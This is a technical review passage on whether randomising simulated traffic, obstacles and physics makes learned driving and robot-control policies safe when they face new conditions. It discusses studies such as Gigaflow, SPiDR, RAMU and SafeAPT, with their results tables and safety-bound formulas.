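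- how much each driver minds a collision, an uncomfortable manoeuvre or a red light, so that some are cautious and others reckless
- the traffic lights, which may change at odd intervals, be missing at one junction or be off everywhere
- attention and braking, with up to 5% of drivers occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% braking hard for no reason

Each simulated driver has access to its own settings but not to other drivers' settings, so it can't count on an approaching car to stop and has to learn to drive defensively. The software leaves the experience of inattentive and suddenly braking drivers out of the training data, so they act only as hazards for the others.

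Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy in simulators built on recorded traffic that it had not been trained on. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymo scenes, a rate of 0.42%, compared with 4.59% for a behaviour-cloned policy trained on Waymo data and tested in the same simulator. The researchers reviewed every collision and attributed 104 to other simulated vehicles, for example one that swerved into the car, and 78 to scenes that began with vehicles or pedestrians already overlapping. They judged the other five avoidable and attributed them to the policy. On nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, none of which they attributed to the policy. They were judging their own system, and an independent reviewer might have found more of the collisions avoidable.

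In Gigaflow itself, the policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents. In that test, cautious copies of the same policy drove all the cars, traffic lights worked normally, and the policy treated vehicles as slightly larger than they were. The figure is therefore much less relevant to novel conditions.

The results show that a policy trained on a few heavily randomised maps can be very safe in unfamiliar simulated traffic. The benchmark results come from one policy trained with all of the randomisation, so they don't show which part of it matters. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained by self-play on a single map of Tartu, Estonia. These policies ignored stop signs. They also performed worse than Gigaflow's policy in tests based on CARLA and Waymo data, probably in part because they relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate.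 Training among inattentive drivers is meant to prevent this reliance, so it may be one of the parts that matter, but the two projects also differed in scale and in how they set rewards.

Even very varied traffic may leave out human habits. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that policies trained purely by self-play can develop effective driving conventions that are incompatible with people. Two cars that learned the same unusual way to settle a standoff would not collide in self-play, but one might hit a human driver who expected something else. Tests with replayed recordings of traffic can only partly detect this problem, because the recorded drivers do not react.

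### Is it the variety that prevents crashes?

The most obvious rival explanation is that reinforcement-learning policies are safer because their training penalises collisions, whereas behaviour cloning does not. The penalty probably does matter. MetaDrive's obstacle test compared deducting the safety cost from the reward with training policies to keep that cost to at most 1 per episode. The table shows averages on the test maps.

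| Training method | Safety cost per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, cost deducted from reward | 3.38 | 80.1% |
| SAC, cost budget | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| PPO, cost deducted from reward | 3.33 | 20.7% |
| PPO, cost budget | 1.82 | 47.7% |
| Behaviour cloning from human driving | 1.00 | 1% |

Switching to a cost budget reduced the safety cost by almost half for both SAC and PPO, with no change in the maps. The success rate fell with SAC and rose with PPO. Both budgeted policies still exceeded their budget on the test maps. The cloned policy's low cost is weak evidence of safety, since it almost never reached its destination.

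But the penalty cannot explain why more training maps made the policies safer. Li, Peng and colleagues compared small and large training sets with both ways of handling the cost. In both cases, policies trained on few maps avoided collisions on those maps but not on new ones. The policies learned to avoid crashes from the penalty, but they needed varied training maps to do so on new maps. This is the best evidence in the driving studies for the second premise, that wide coverage helps a policy keep avoiding hazards in new conditions.

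Some of the improvement in safety clearly comes from the amount of practice. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy at different stages of training on a highway where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million simulated steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but rarely merged from the far lanes, and after 100 billion, they all got through without incident. The randomisation stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from practice. Gigaflow's full training run covered 1.6 billion km, and a developer who copied its randomisation but used much less computation should not expect the same safety.

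MetaDrive's scene-count experiments are less open to this objection. Li, Peng and colleagues trained every policy in the obstacle test for 500,000 steps, so policies trained on more maps spent less time on each map but still did better on new ones. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues also capped training at 24 hours on a single graphics processor, which limited the extra practice that could come with a larger set of scenes.

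Neither study rules out a third explanation, that larger sets help because they contain a greater number of difficult scenes. A hundred scenes chosen at random may include no roundabouts, while 10,000 probably include many. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates in the self-play study, and the policy also often had trouble at crowded intersections and on fast highways. If most of the benefit comes from a small number of hazardous scenes, a developer could get it with less data by collecting those scenes. One could check this by training one policy on random scenes and another on an equal number of scenes selected for near-collisions, then testing both on the same new scenes.

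TerraZero's results in rare situations fit this explanation. Its training deliberately includes construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers, and Wu and colleagues tested one policy on 335 scenes with such hazards. The policy stayed fairly safe in these scenes but often failed to get through them. It scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions that were its fault, compared with 99.0 in ordinary traffic, but only 67.1 for progress along the route, compared with 92.9. Without a policy trained only on ordinary traffic for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether practice with hazards made this one safer, more hesitant or both.

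### Drones and ground robots

CAD2RL, by Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine (2016), was an early use of varied training environments in flight. It trained a drone to avoid collisions using only randomised computer renderings of indoor spaces, then flew it in real buildings. At the time, most learned controllers needed real images.

More recent studies of drones and ground robots often use varied obstacle layouts by default and compare other parts of the system, so their results help show how much variety can achieve alone. *CMRL* (2026) compares four versions of a drone policy, all trained in the same environment for the same number of iterations, so variety cannot explain the differences in their success rates. The plain version succeeded 48% of the time. Adding either a memory or a collision-awareness component raised this to 75–78%, and adding both raised it to 94%.

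*Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization* (2026) reports crashes as well as successes. In each of 1,000 test episodes, a simulated robot has to reach a goal among 37 obstacles. The software rearranges the obstacles and the robot's cameras before each episode. The last column shows the remaining episodes, calculated by subtracting crashes and successes from the total.

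| Version of the policy | Crash rate | Success rate | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8% | 88% | 4% |
| Without an extra training objective | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Without that objective or an input mask | 12% | 76% | 12% |

The full method was the safest and most successful. But of the two reduced versions, the one that crashed less also reached fewer goals, because a quarter of its episodes ended in neither a crash nor a success.

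*RVN-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate by camera, avoids part of this problem by counting collisions per kilometre, so a robot can't improve its score by covering less ground. Its imitation-learning policies train on 320,000 trajectories from 800 scenes, and one version replaces 6.25% of the expert trajectories with negative examples. Because the number of trajectories stays the same, comparing the versions separates the effect of hazard coverage from the effect of data quantity.

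Some developers now choose hazards deliberately instead of relying on random layouts to produce them. A common method is a curriculum, in which training becomes harder as the robot improves. *SEA-Nav* (2026) describes one for four-legged robots in cluttered spaces. When the robot hits something, the software can end the episode and return the robot to where it was about two seconds earlier, so that it practises the difficult moment without repeating the whole route. This gives the robot more experience of hazards without adding new rooms. The resets are rare at first, while the robot is still learning to reach its goal, and become more frequent as it improves.

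*MM-Nav* (2025) trains three teacher policies, each on a different kind of hazard. One learns to cross large spaces full of stationary obstacles, another to squeeze through narrow corridors, and a third to avoid moving obstacles. All three then teach a single VLA. This approach is more likely to provide enough practice with each kind of hazard than training on one large random mixture.

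## Randomised physics and the risk of being safe only on average

Nearly all the evidence from driving comes from policies that trained and drove in simulators, so it leaves out the reality gap. The third premise is that a policy that is safe on average across many varied simulators will be safe on the real robot. Researchers have tested versions of this premise on a remote-controlled car, two four-legged robots and two arms. On the car and one of the four-legged robots, policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within their safety limit in simulation but exceeded it on the hardware.

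### A limit on the average

Engineers often state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the robot earns a reward for progress and separately incurs a safety cost for dangerous steps. Training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep their cost within a budget:

$$\max_\pi\ J_p(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_p(\pi)\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $p$ is the dynamics, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. $J_p(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $C_p(\pi)$ is the expected total safety cost and $d$ is the cost budget. Both totals weight step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later steps count for less. Because cost and reward are separate, a robot cannot make up for collisions by finishing sooner. The cost budgets in MetaDrive's obstacle test worked the same way.

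Domain randomisation replaces the single $p$ with a whole family of simulators. If $\xi$ stands for the properties that vary, such as friction and mass, $\mu$ for the distribution from which the software draws them, and $\hat p_\xi$ for the resulting simulator, the usual formulation averages both totals:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[J_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\le d$$

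Suppose the kitchen arm trains in ten equally likely simulators with a cost budget of 10. In nine of them it never comes near the bottle and has a cost of 0. In the tenth, where the motors respond late, it repeatedly hits the bottle and has a cost of 50. The average cost is 5, half the budget, so the policy counts as safe. If the real motors also respond late, the real cost will be around 50, five times the budget.

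Because costs are never negative, keeping the average at or below 10 means that at most a fifth of the simulators can have a cost of 50 or more. But the developer doesn't know whether the real robot resembles one of those simulators. The cost in each simulator is also an average over episodes, so a policy with no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth still meets the limit.

### Accurate simulators and an unsafe policy

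Making every simulator more accurate does not remove the problem. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a small example. A robot chooses one of two actions at the start and then stays permanently in one of two states. The first state brings a reward of 1 and a safety cost of 1 at every step, and the second brings neither. Either action can lead to either state, and every simulator slightly underestimates the chance of ending up in the first. The table uses an error of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a discount factor of 0.9, which give the example a budget of 4.95.

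| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the costly state in every simulator | $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ = 55% | $\tfrac12$ = 50% |
| Chance of the costly state in reality | $\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$ = 60% | $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ = 55% |
| Expected cost in every simulator | 4.95 | 4.50 |
| Expected cost in reality | 5.40 | 4.95 |

The policy earns reward only in the state that counts against the safety budget, so training steers the policy towards action 1, which exactly meets the budget in simulation. In reality, action 1 exceeds the budget by 9%, and only a policy that always takes action 2 is safe. The same thing happens with any nonzero error, however small.

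All the simulators in the example are identical, so averaging does not cause the failure. They share one error, which drawing more of them would not reveal. Plain randomisation can therefore fail because the average hides a dangerous simulator or because all the simulators are wrong in the same direction. The excess is small, so the example shows only that plain randomisation comes without a guarantee. The excess is $\varepsilon/(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$ of the budget, which is at most a third for the errors that the proof allows (up to 0.25).

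### How far the real cost can exceed the simulated one

As and colleagues then derive an upper limit on the real cost, where $p^*$ is the dynamics of the real robot:

$$C_{p^*}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\hat p_\xi}(\pi)\big]\;+\;\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D(\hat p_\xi,p^*)(s,a)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the average cost in simulation. In the second, $D$ measures how far a simulator's predictions of the next state are from what really happens after action $a$ in state $s$. It is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the predicted states would have to shift to match the real ones. The inner average is over the states and actions that the policy reaches in simulation. $L_C$ is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

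In the example above, $L_C$ is 10, because the two final states are one unit apart and their future costs are 10 and 0. The factor multiplying the average error is therefore $0.9\times10/0.1 = 90$. The simulators are wrong only at the first step, by 0.05. That step carries a tenth of the total weight, so the average error is 0.005. The limit is $4.95 + 90\times0.005 = 5.40$, which equals the real cost.

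Because of the factor of 90, a tiny error in each prediction can become a large error in the total, since each error affects everything that follows. The formula also implies that a developer can lower the limit without improving the simulator, by training a policy that avoids states where the simulator is inaccurate. For instance, a robot car could avoid fast turns if its simulators model skidding badly.

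### A penalty where simulators disagree

Nobody can calculate $D$ in advance, because it depends on the unknown real dynamics. SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", uses disagreement among simulators as a stand-in. It feeds the same state and action to $n$ randomly drawn simulators and measures how much their predicted next states differ:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\big),\qquad \tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

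Here $s_{i,j}$ is component $j$ of the state that simulator $i$ predicts, such as one joint angle. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement adds to the safety cost $c$, and $\tilde c$ is the penalised cost. As and colleagues mapped the disagreement for a cart that has to balance a pole. It grew with the force on the cart. Whenever there was any force, the disagreement peaked with the pole nearly upright, where small differences quickly determine which way the pole falls.

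Training then goes as follows:

1. The software draws a set of simulators in which to run the policy, and $n$ further simulators for each of them.
2. The policy chooses an action in each main simulator, which computes the next state, the reward and the ordinary safety cost.
3. The $n$ extra simulators each predict the next state from the same starting state and action.
4. The software calculates $v$ from these predictions and adds $\lambda v$ to the cost of the step.
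5. The episode continues from the main simulator's next state, and the software records the reward and the penalised cost.
6. A standard method for constrained reinforcement learning uses the recordings to improve the policy, with the budget now applying to the penalised cost.

Only the third and fourth steps differ from ordinary domain randomisation, so a developer can add them to existing training software. Eight extra simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget in all three simulated walking and running tasks tested. Using up to 128 changed the reward little, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

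### What the guarantee assumes

As and colleagues prove that a policy that solves the penalised problem also meets the budget on the real robot. The proof uses an ideal penalty, based on the true error of the worst simulator in the family. It assumes that this error is finite, that some policy can meet the penalised budget, and that a small change in state causes only a proportionally small change in future cost. The last condition is harder to meet when the robot touches objects, because a millimetre can separate a near miss from a broken bottle. The constant of proportionality, $L_C$, may then be so large that the limit is useless in practice.

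A second result connects the ideal penalty to the disagreement that SPiDR actually measures. With high probability,

$$D_{\max}\ \le\ k_1 v + k_2\varepsilon + r_n,$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the error of the worst simulator for a given state and action, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. The remainder $r_n$ shrinks towards zero as the number of extra simulators grows. The term $k_2\varepsilon$ doesn't, because $\varepsilon$ is the assumed limit on how far the real dynamics, or any single simulator, may lie from the average simulator. The measure of distance behind $\varepsilon$ is infinite if the real robot can do something that none of the simulators can. A greasy bowl that slips from the gripper would therefore fall outside the guarantee if every simulated bowl stays put.

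The result also assumes that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount. Otherwise, simulators that all made the same mistake would give identical predictions, and the penalty would be zero exactly where the robot needed it. The assumption is mild, according to As and colleagues, because real systems are noisy. However, noise can make predictions differ without making them differ most where the simulators are most wrong.

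The constants are unknown too, so developers have to choose $\lambda$ by experiment. As and colleagues start with a value that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost, then lower it over successive trials on the real robot until the measured cost comes close to the budget. If the first value is high enough, the first trial is safe and later ones only improve performance, but developers have to judge what is high enough before that first trial.

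### Tests on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues trained policies for two robots entirely in simulation. The first was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal among three obstacles. The safety cost of hitting an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted for more, and leaving the arena added to the cost. The second was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to walk and turn on command. It incurred a safety cost of 1 at every step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its limit, because extreme joint angles can make the legs hit each other.

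The experiments included five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. On both robots, the policy trained with plain domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware, while SPiDR stayed within it. Repeating the Go1 test with a different learning algorithm gave the same result.

Greater safety didn't reduce performance much. The SPiDR car drove more slowly but did better at its task, because the other car often overshot the goal. On the Go1, the two policies lost about the same amount of reward in the move from simulation to hardware. Penalising uncertain states can in principle keep a robot away from places that are safe and useful, but that had little effect here.

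SPiDR completed every trial on the Go1 without a fall. RAMU, a rival method, followed the commands in only 12% of trials (± 4.8 points) with its default settings and fell in the rest. The comparison is unfair to RAMU because it trained in a single simulator with no randomised physics. As and colleagues think this probably explains most of its falls, and suggest combining the two methods.

These results are good evidence against the third premise as a general rule, since two very different robots were safe on average in training and unsafe in use. They are weaker evidence that SPiDR is reliable. Ten trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 26%. There may have been more than ten trials, because 12% is not a whole number of trials out of ten. If five separately trained policies had ten trials each, the upper limit would be about 6%. As and colleagues also chose $\lambda$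 partly from trials on the same robots, so the results do not show how well a developer's first attempt on a new robot would work. On the Go1, the limit applied to how far a joint could bend, so breaking it was a warning sign rather than an accident.

Two simpler remedies did not work for the car, the first of which was to randomise more widely. In a simulated test, As and colleagues expanded the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to as much as 0.1–0.9, and the policy still exceeded its budget. The test simulator included tyre forces that the training simulators left out, and probably no throttle setting can reproduce the effect of a slipping tyre. They accept that wider ranges may improve safety in other problems.

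The other remedy was to train with a stricter budget. Reducing it to 7.5 or 0 lowered the cost on the real car, but not enough. With a budget of 0, training found no policy that met the limit even in simulation. A stricter budget also adds the same caution everywhere, whereas SPiDR adds caution mainly where the simulators disagree.

### Giving bad cases more weight

Developers can also use worst-case training, which requires the policy to meet the budget in the most dangerous simulator. In the kitchen example, it would count the cost as 50 and reject the policy. This protects against a hidden dangerous case, but the calculation is difficult, and a single implausible simulator can make the robot overcautious.

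RAMU ("risk-averse model uncertainty") lies in between. In *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Queeney and Benosman (2023) take each movement recorded in a single simulator and create five altered versions, with every component of the movement up to 20% larger or smaller. They then average the five predicted costs, giving higher costs more weight. By their formula, the highest cost gets about 46% of the weight, and the others get 23%, 15%, 10% and 6%. They treat reward the same way, giving the lowest value the most weight.

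With the same formula, the ten kitchen simulators would have a weighted cost of about 15 instead of 5, which is over the budget of 10. (This is only an illustration, since RAMU applies the weights to each movement and not to the totals of whole simulators.)

Queeney and Benosman compared several methods on five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and running on four legs. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the safety budget allowed 100 of them to be unsafe. After training, they changed one physical property, such as the length of a walking robot's torso, and checked whether each policy still met the budget. The table shows reward and cost (the number of unsafe steps) relative to training in a single simulator with a safety budget.

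| Training method | Share of tests within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, same property as in the test | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU, equal weights | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| RAMU, more weight on bad cases | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Adversarial training | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

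Varied physics made the policies considerably safer, which is direct evidence that diversity can improve safety. It also raised the reward. The policies trained on only the middle half of the test range, so the benefit probably extends somewhat beyond the conditions they had practised. But about a quarter of the tests still exceeded the budget, and varying the wrong property was hardly better than varying nothing. For the walking robot, varying the friction of its feet evidently did little to prepare it for a longer torso.

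The same distinction helps explain why plain randomisation did so badly in the simulated tests in *SPiDR*. In most of those tasks, As and colleagues deliberately changed properties that had been fixed in training. SPiDR met the limit in all six tasks, which suggests that its penalty gives some protection against changes in properties that the developer did not vary. RAMU did about as well on four of the tasks, but only SPiDR met the limit on the simulated race car.

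Giving more weight to bad cases improved safety less than variety did. It raised RAMU's share of safe tests from 74% to 80%, four points above randomisation of the right property. A difference of that size could easily depend on the choice of tasks. The fall in cost is clearer, from 0.72 with randomisation to 0.51 with RAMU, but the robot also earned about 5% less reward.

Adversarial training, an approximate form of worst-case training, had the lowest safety cost. A second policy controls 5% of the actions and learns to cause as much safety cost as possible. Reward was 8% lower than with randomisation of the right property but still higher than with a single simulator. That loss of reward seems small for the improvement in safety, at least on these tasks. Such an adversary is harmless in a simulator, but letting one control a real arm during training would be a poor idea.

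### Using data from the real robot

The methods described so far try to prepare a policy for a robot it has never controlled. If developers can first record some data on the robot, they can check whether the training conditions resemble those in the data. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, UARL, that includes this check. UARL starts with little randomisation and adds more only when the data suggest the policy needs it.

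UARL trains several critics, networks that estimate how much reward will follow from a state and an action. Training makes them accurate on data from the current randomisation range and pushes their estimates apart on data from a slightly wider one. The developer then runs them on recordings from the real robot. If their estimates differ by more than a threshold, the real robot probably lies outside the current range, so the software widens the range, continues training and checks again. A policy may run on the robot only once the difference is within the threshold.

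Danesh and colleagues tried this on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, using ten recordings made with an existing safe policy. The first version had trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the body. It walked steadily in simulation but failed the check. The next version, trained with up to 3 kg either way, passed. It then walked for 60 seconds at a time on concrete, carpet and smooth terrazzo, and carried a 3 kg load, without falling or overloading a motor. The simulator's default range was 5 kg either way.

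The physical trials used only the version that passed, so they don't show that the rejected one would have failed or that the 5 kg range would have been worse. In simulation, Danesh and colleagues ran policies without the check, and those whose critics differed more earned much less reward. However, the critics estimate reward, not safety cost. A policy could pass because every critic correctly predicts fast progress, even if it brings the robot close to an obstacle. UARL also widens one property at a time, and it needs recordings that represent the conditions the robot will work in.

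Another option is to keep training the robot once it is in use. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, first trained an arm in simulation with very wide randomisation and a limit on safety cost. Joint stiffness and damping, for example, ranged from 10 to 1,000. The arm had to reach towards a target and hold its position, and an episode ended if a joint turned too far.

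After this varied training, the policy still reached the joint limits on the real arm for some targets, which is another counterexample to the third premise. Josifovski and colleagues then compared four ways of continuing to train on the real arm. When they optimised only the reward, the arm learned to move faster, overshot the targets and hit its limits. When they included the safety cost, it slowed down near the targets and broke the limits less often, but gained less reward. Adding a penalty for changing the parts of the policy that had mattered most in simulation slowed learning but kept the arm from getting worse at targets it was not practising.

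In a second task, the arm had to grasp a box without hitting the stand beneath it. Continued training raised the success rate on the real arm from 20% to 60% and removed the safety cost that remained after simulation. Those percentages would fit one attempt by each of five trained policies. If so, successful grasps rose from one to three, which could be due to chance. The method also took 100 practice episodes on the real arm, any of which could have ended in a collision. Josifovski and colleagues assume that real conditions stay within the randomisation range, and their method can't detect when conditions fall outside it.

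### One simulated world or many

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) provides the clearest hardware evidence in favour of diversity. It builds a large collection of policies in simulation, one for each small region of possible goals. For a robot arm that plays a form of table hockey, each policy sends the puck to a different spot. The software tests every policy under a range of simulated conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and records the policy's lowest safety score. If two policies reach the same region, the software keeps the one whose lowest score is higher.

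This avoids the weakness of averaging, because a policy that is safe in nine simulators and dangerous in the tenth gets its score from the tenth.

On the real robot, a statistical model then predicts the safety and reward of every policy in the collection, starting from the simulated scores and updating its predictions after each attempt. Among the policies whose predicted safety is above the limit by a margin for uncertainty, the software picks the one with the greatest expected improvement.

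Kaushik and colleagues compared the full method with two other versions. One built its collection under a single simulated condition, and the other used varied conditions but did not update its safety predictions from real attempts. The table shows the average number of safety violations per experiment. Each experiment had 20 attempts in simulation or 15 on the real arm.

| Task | Varied conditions, updated predictions | Single condition, updated predictions | Varied conditions, no safety updates |
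|---|---|---|---|
| Landing on an asteroid (simulated) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Reaching with a flat arm (simulated) | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Hockey (simulated) | 0.07 | 0.73 | 15.73 |
| Hockey (real arm) | 0.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

On the real arm, a violation meant that the puck came within 10 cm of a marked edge. This happened in a fifth of all shots with a single simulated condition, but never in 120 shots with varied conditions. Across eight runs of the experiment, each with a newly generated collection, the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Performance was also better with varied conditions, where the best score before any violation averaged 0.97 out of 1, compared with 0.79 with a single condition.

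The varied version also used more simulation, because the software ran every policy under every condition. The extra simulation is unlikely to explain the result, since repeating a shot with the same friction adds almost no information. It is less clear how much of the benefit depends on using the lowest score. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of variety, because the lowest score and the average are the same when there is only one condition. A third collection, with varied conditions and average scores, would show whether variety alone is enough.

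The last column of the table shows the risk of relying on simulated variety alone. Without updates from real attempts, the software relied on the simulated safety scores and chose the policy with the highest predicted reward. In simulated hockey, it broke the limit in more than three-quarters of its attempts, even though the policies it chose from had been selected for safety under varied friction. On the real arm, it had more violations than the version that used a single simulated condition but updated its predictions.

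## How wide to randomise physics, and what it costs in performance

Danesh and colleagues' four-legged robot walked safely after training on a narrower range of body weights than the simulator's default. A wider range covers more conditions, but a policy that can't tell which conditions it faces has to act in a way that works in all of them, so it will often be slower or more cautious than it needs to be. The fourth premise, that the loss in task success is acceptable, depends on how much this lowers performance.

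### Stopping within half a metre

Suppose a wheeled robot must always be able to stop within 0.5 m. If it brakes as hard as the floor allows, its stopping distance is

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the friction between wheels and floor, and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². To be safe on every floor with friction between 0.5 and 0.7, the robot has to be able to stop at 0.5, so it may travel at 2.2 m/s. To be safe between 0.2 and 1.0, it may travel at only 1.4 m/s.

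If the real friction is 0.3, the first robot needs 0.83 m to stop and overruns, while the second stops in 0.33 m. If the real friction is 0.6, both are safe, but the second takes 7.1 seconds to cover 10 m, compared with 4.5 seconds for the first.

Extending the range from 0.5–0.7 to 0.5–1.0 covers more floors without slowing the robot, but extending it down to 0.2 reduces the robot's speed by 37%. Widening the range therefore slows the robot only where the added conditions require different behaviour.

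A wide range also doesn't guarantee that training will find the safe speed. Suppose the robot earns one point for each metre per second of speed and loses $c$ points if it overruns, with friction drawn evenly between 0.2 and 1.0. Its expected score is

$$v - c\,\frac{v^2/9.81-0.2}{0.8},$$

where the fraction is the chance of overrunning at speeds between 1.4 and 3.1 m/s. The best speed in that interval is about $3.9/c$. With a penalty of 2 points, the robot does best at 1.96 m/s and overruns in 24% of episodes. It slows to 1.4 m/s only if the penalty is at least 2.8 points. So the policy may accept frequent accidents on slippery floors even though it has practised on them.

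### Estimating friction from recent motion

The robot can partly avoid this trade-off by estimating the floor's friction. It could start at 1.4 m/s and brake briefly. If it slows by 2.9 m/s each second, friction is about 0.3 and it can speed up to 1.7 m/s. On a floor with friction 0.7, it could travel at 2.6 m/s, faster than either fixed policy.

One well-known way to train such a policy is rapid motor adaptation (RMA). During simulation, the policy receives a short numerical summary of the true physical conditions. A second network learns to estimate that summary from the robot's recent movements and actions. On the real robot, where the true values are unknown, the policy uses this estimate instead. He and Xu report that RMA let a four-legged robot adapt within a fraction of a second. The policy with memory in Peng and colleagues' puck experiments probably benefited in a similar way.

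Adaptation has its own risks. A friction estimate that is 20% too high makes the stopping distance 20% too long, or 0.6 m instead of 0.5 m. The estimate also describes the floor the robot has just crossed. A robot travelling at 2.6 m/s that moves from a floor with friction 0.7 to a wet patch with friction 0.3 needs 1.17 m to stop, more than it would under either fixed policy. Even a half-second delay matters, because the robot covers 1.3 m in that time.

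Adaptation may also fall short in extreme conditions. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, argue that methods such as RMA struggle under severe disturbances, because the second network can then no longer work out the physical conditions well. They propose retraining a two-legged robot's policy for the particular conditions it will face, such as a payload of 80% of the robot's own weight or an oiled floor:

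1. They train a policy in randomised simulation, together with a network that predicts the robot's next state.
2. They record the real robot in the new conditions, using several versions of the policy, some with noise added to their actions.
3. They adjust the prediction network to fit these recordings.
4. They continue training the policy inside the adjusted network, with no further practice on the robot.

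The recordings in the second step must vary because a network fitted to one policy's movements can make plausible but wrong predictions about other movements. Dai and colleagues keep the variety moderate, partly so that the robot stays controllable. Still, the robot must first walk on the oiled floor using a policy not trained for it, so any falls at that stage are a drawback of the method.

### What wider ranges cost walking robots

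Developers choose very different ranges for similar machines. In two recent projects on humanoid walking, *SSR* (2026) draws ground friction from 0.2 to 1.25, and *RPL* (2026) from 0.5 to 1.25. *SSR* also adds up to 12.5 kg to the robot's body, while *RPL* adds up to 3 kg. In the stopping example, lowering the minimum friction from 0.5 to 0.2 would alone reduce the speed by 37%. A humanoid stops by stepping rather than by braking wheels, so the real difference may be much smaller.

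Early studies measured the performance lost to randomisation on four-legged robots. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a small robot called Minitaur, rewarding forward progress and penalising energy use. They randomised ten properties, setting most ranges from measurements plus a small margin. They varied mass by 20% either way, but varied inertia, which they could only estimate, by 50%.

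In simulated tests, policies trained with randomisation had a lower average reward than policies trained without it, but their rewards varied less. A policy trained without randomisation did better than the randomised ones when the robot's inertia was as expected, but could do much worse when it was not. The tests probably somewhat overstated the loss in performance from randomisation, because they changed one property at a time and kept the others at their normal values. Training had varied all of them together, which produced harder combinations than the tests did.

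Randomisation reduced the loss of performance on the real robot. The best results came from combining it with a policy that received only four sensor readings. The top three policies of this kind stayed upright in all nine runs. But randomisation did not make up for an inaccurate simulator. Policies trained with random pushes in a simulator without realistic motors and delays still did badly on the robot.

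In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) questioned whether randomisation was needed. Their policies for the four-legged Laikago worked on the real robot without randomisation. Adding it lowered the top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s, both in simulation and on hardware.

They also measured how much disturbance a policy could withstand before the robot lost its balance, which is closer to a safety test than measuring speed is. The table shows simulated results, averaged over three training runs, for pacing policies that received no measurement of the body's speed.

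| Largest disturbance tolerated | Without randomisation | With randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Added mass | 18 kg | 9 kg |
| Delay | 12 ms | 38 ms |
| Sideways push | 22 N | 13 N |

Randomisation made these policies much better at handling delay but apparently worse at handling added mass and pushes. The real robot's delay was under 4 ms, so the extra tolerance to delay did not help. Tolerance to added mass fell even though training had varied the mass by 20%. The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain because each setting had only three runs. Neither kind of policy worked on the real robot, which often fell sideways because the policies had no measurement of its speed.

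Xie and colleagues conclude that randomisation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings and recommend varying only the properties that matter in simulated tests. When they randomised delay alone, up to 20 ms, the robot tolerated delays of up to 32 ms instead of 17 ms, both in simulation and on hardware. The advice is limited as a safety measure because tests can reveal only the problems that someone thought to test for.

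Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain why widening a randomisation range may not help. Changing the mass or friction in a simulator has the same effect on motion as adding certain torques at the joints. A wider range makes those torques larger, but it can't produce kinds of torque that the simulator's equations leave out, such as those from uneven friction inside a gearbox. They therefore replace the usual randomisation with a small neural network, redrawn at random for every episode, that computes extra torques from the robot's state. Their policies were more robust than those from existing methods, both in simulation and on a real 100 kg humanoid.

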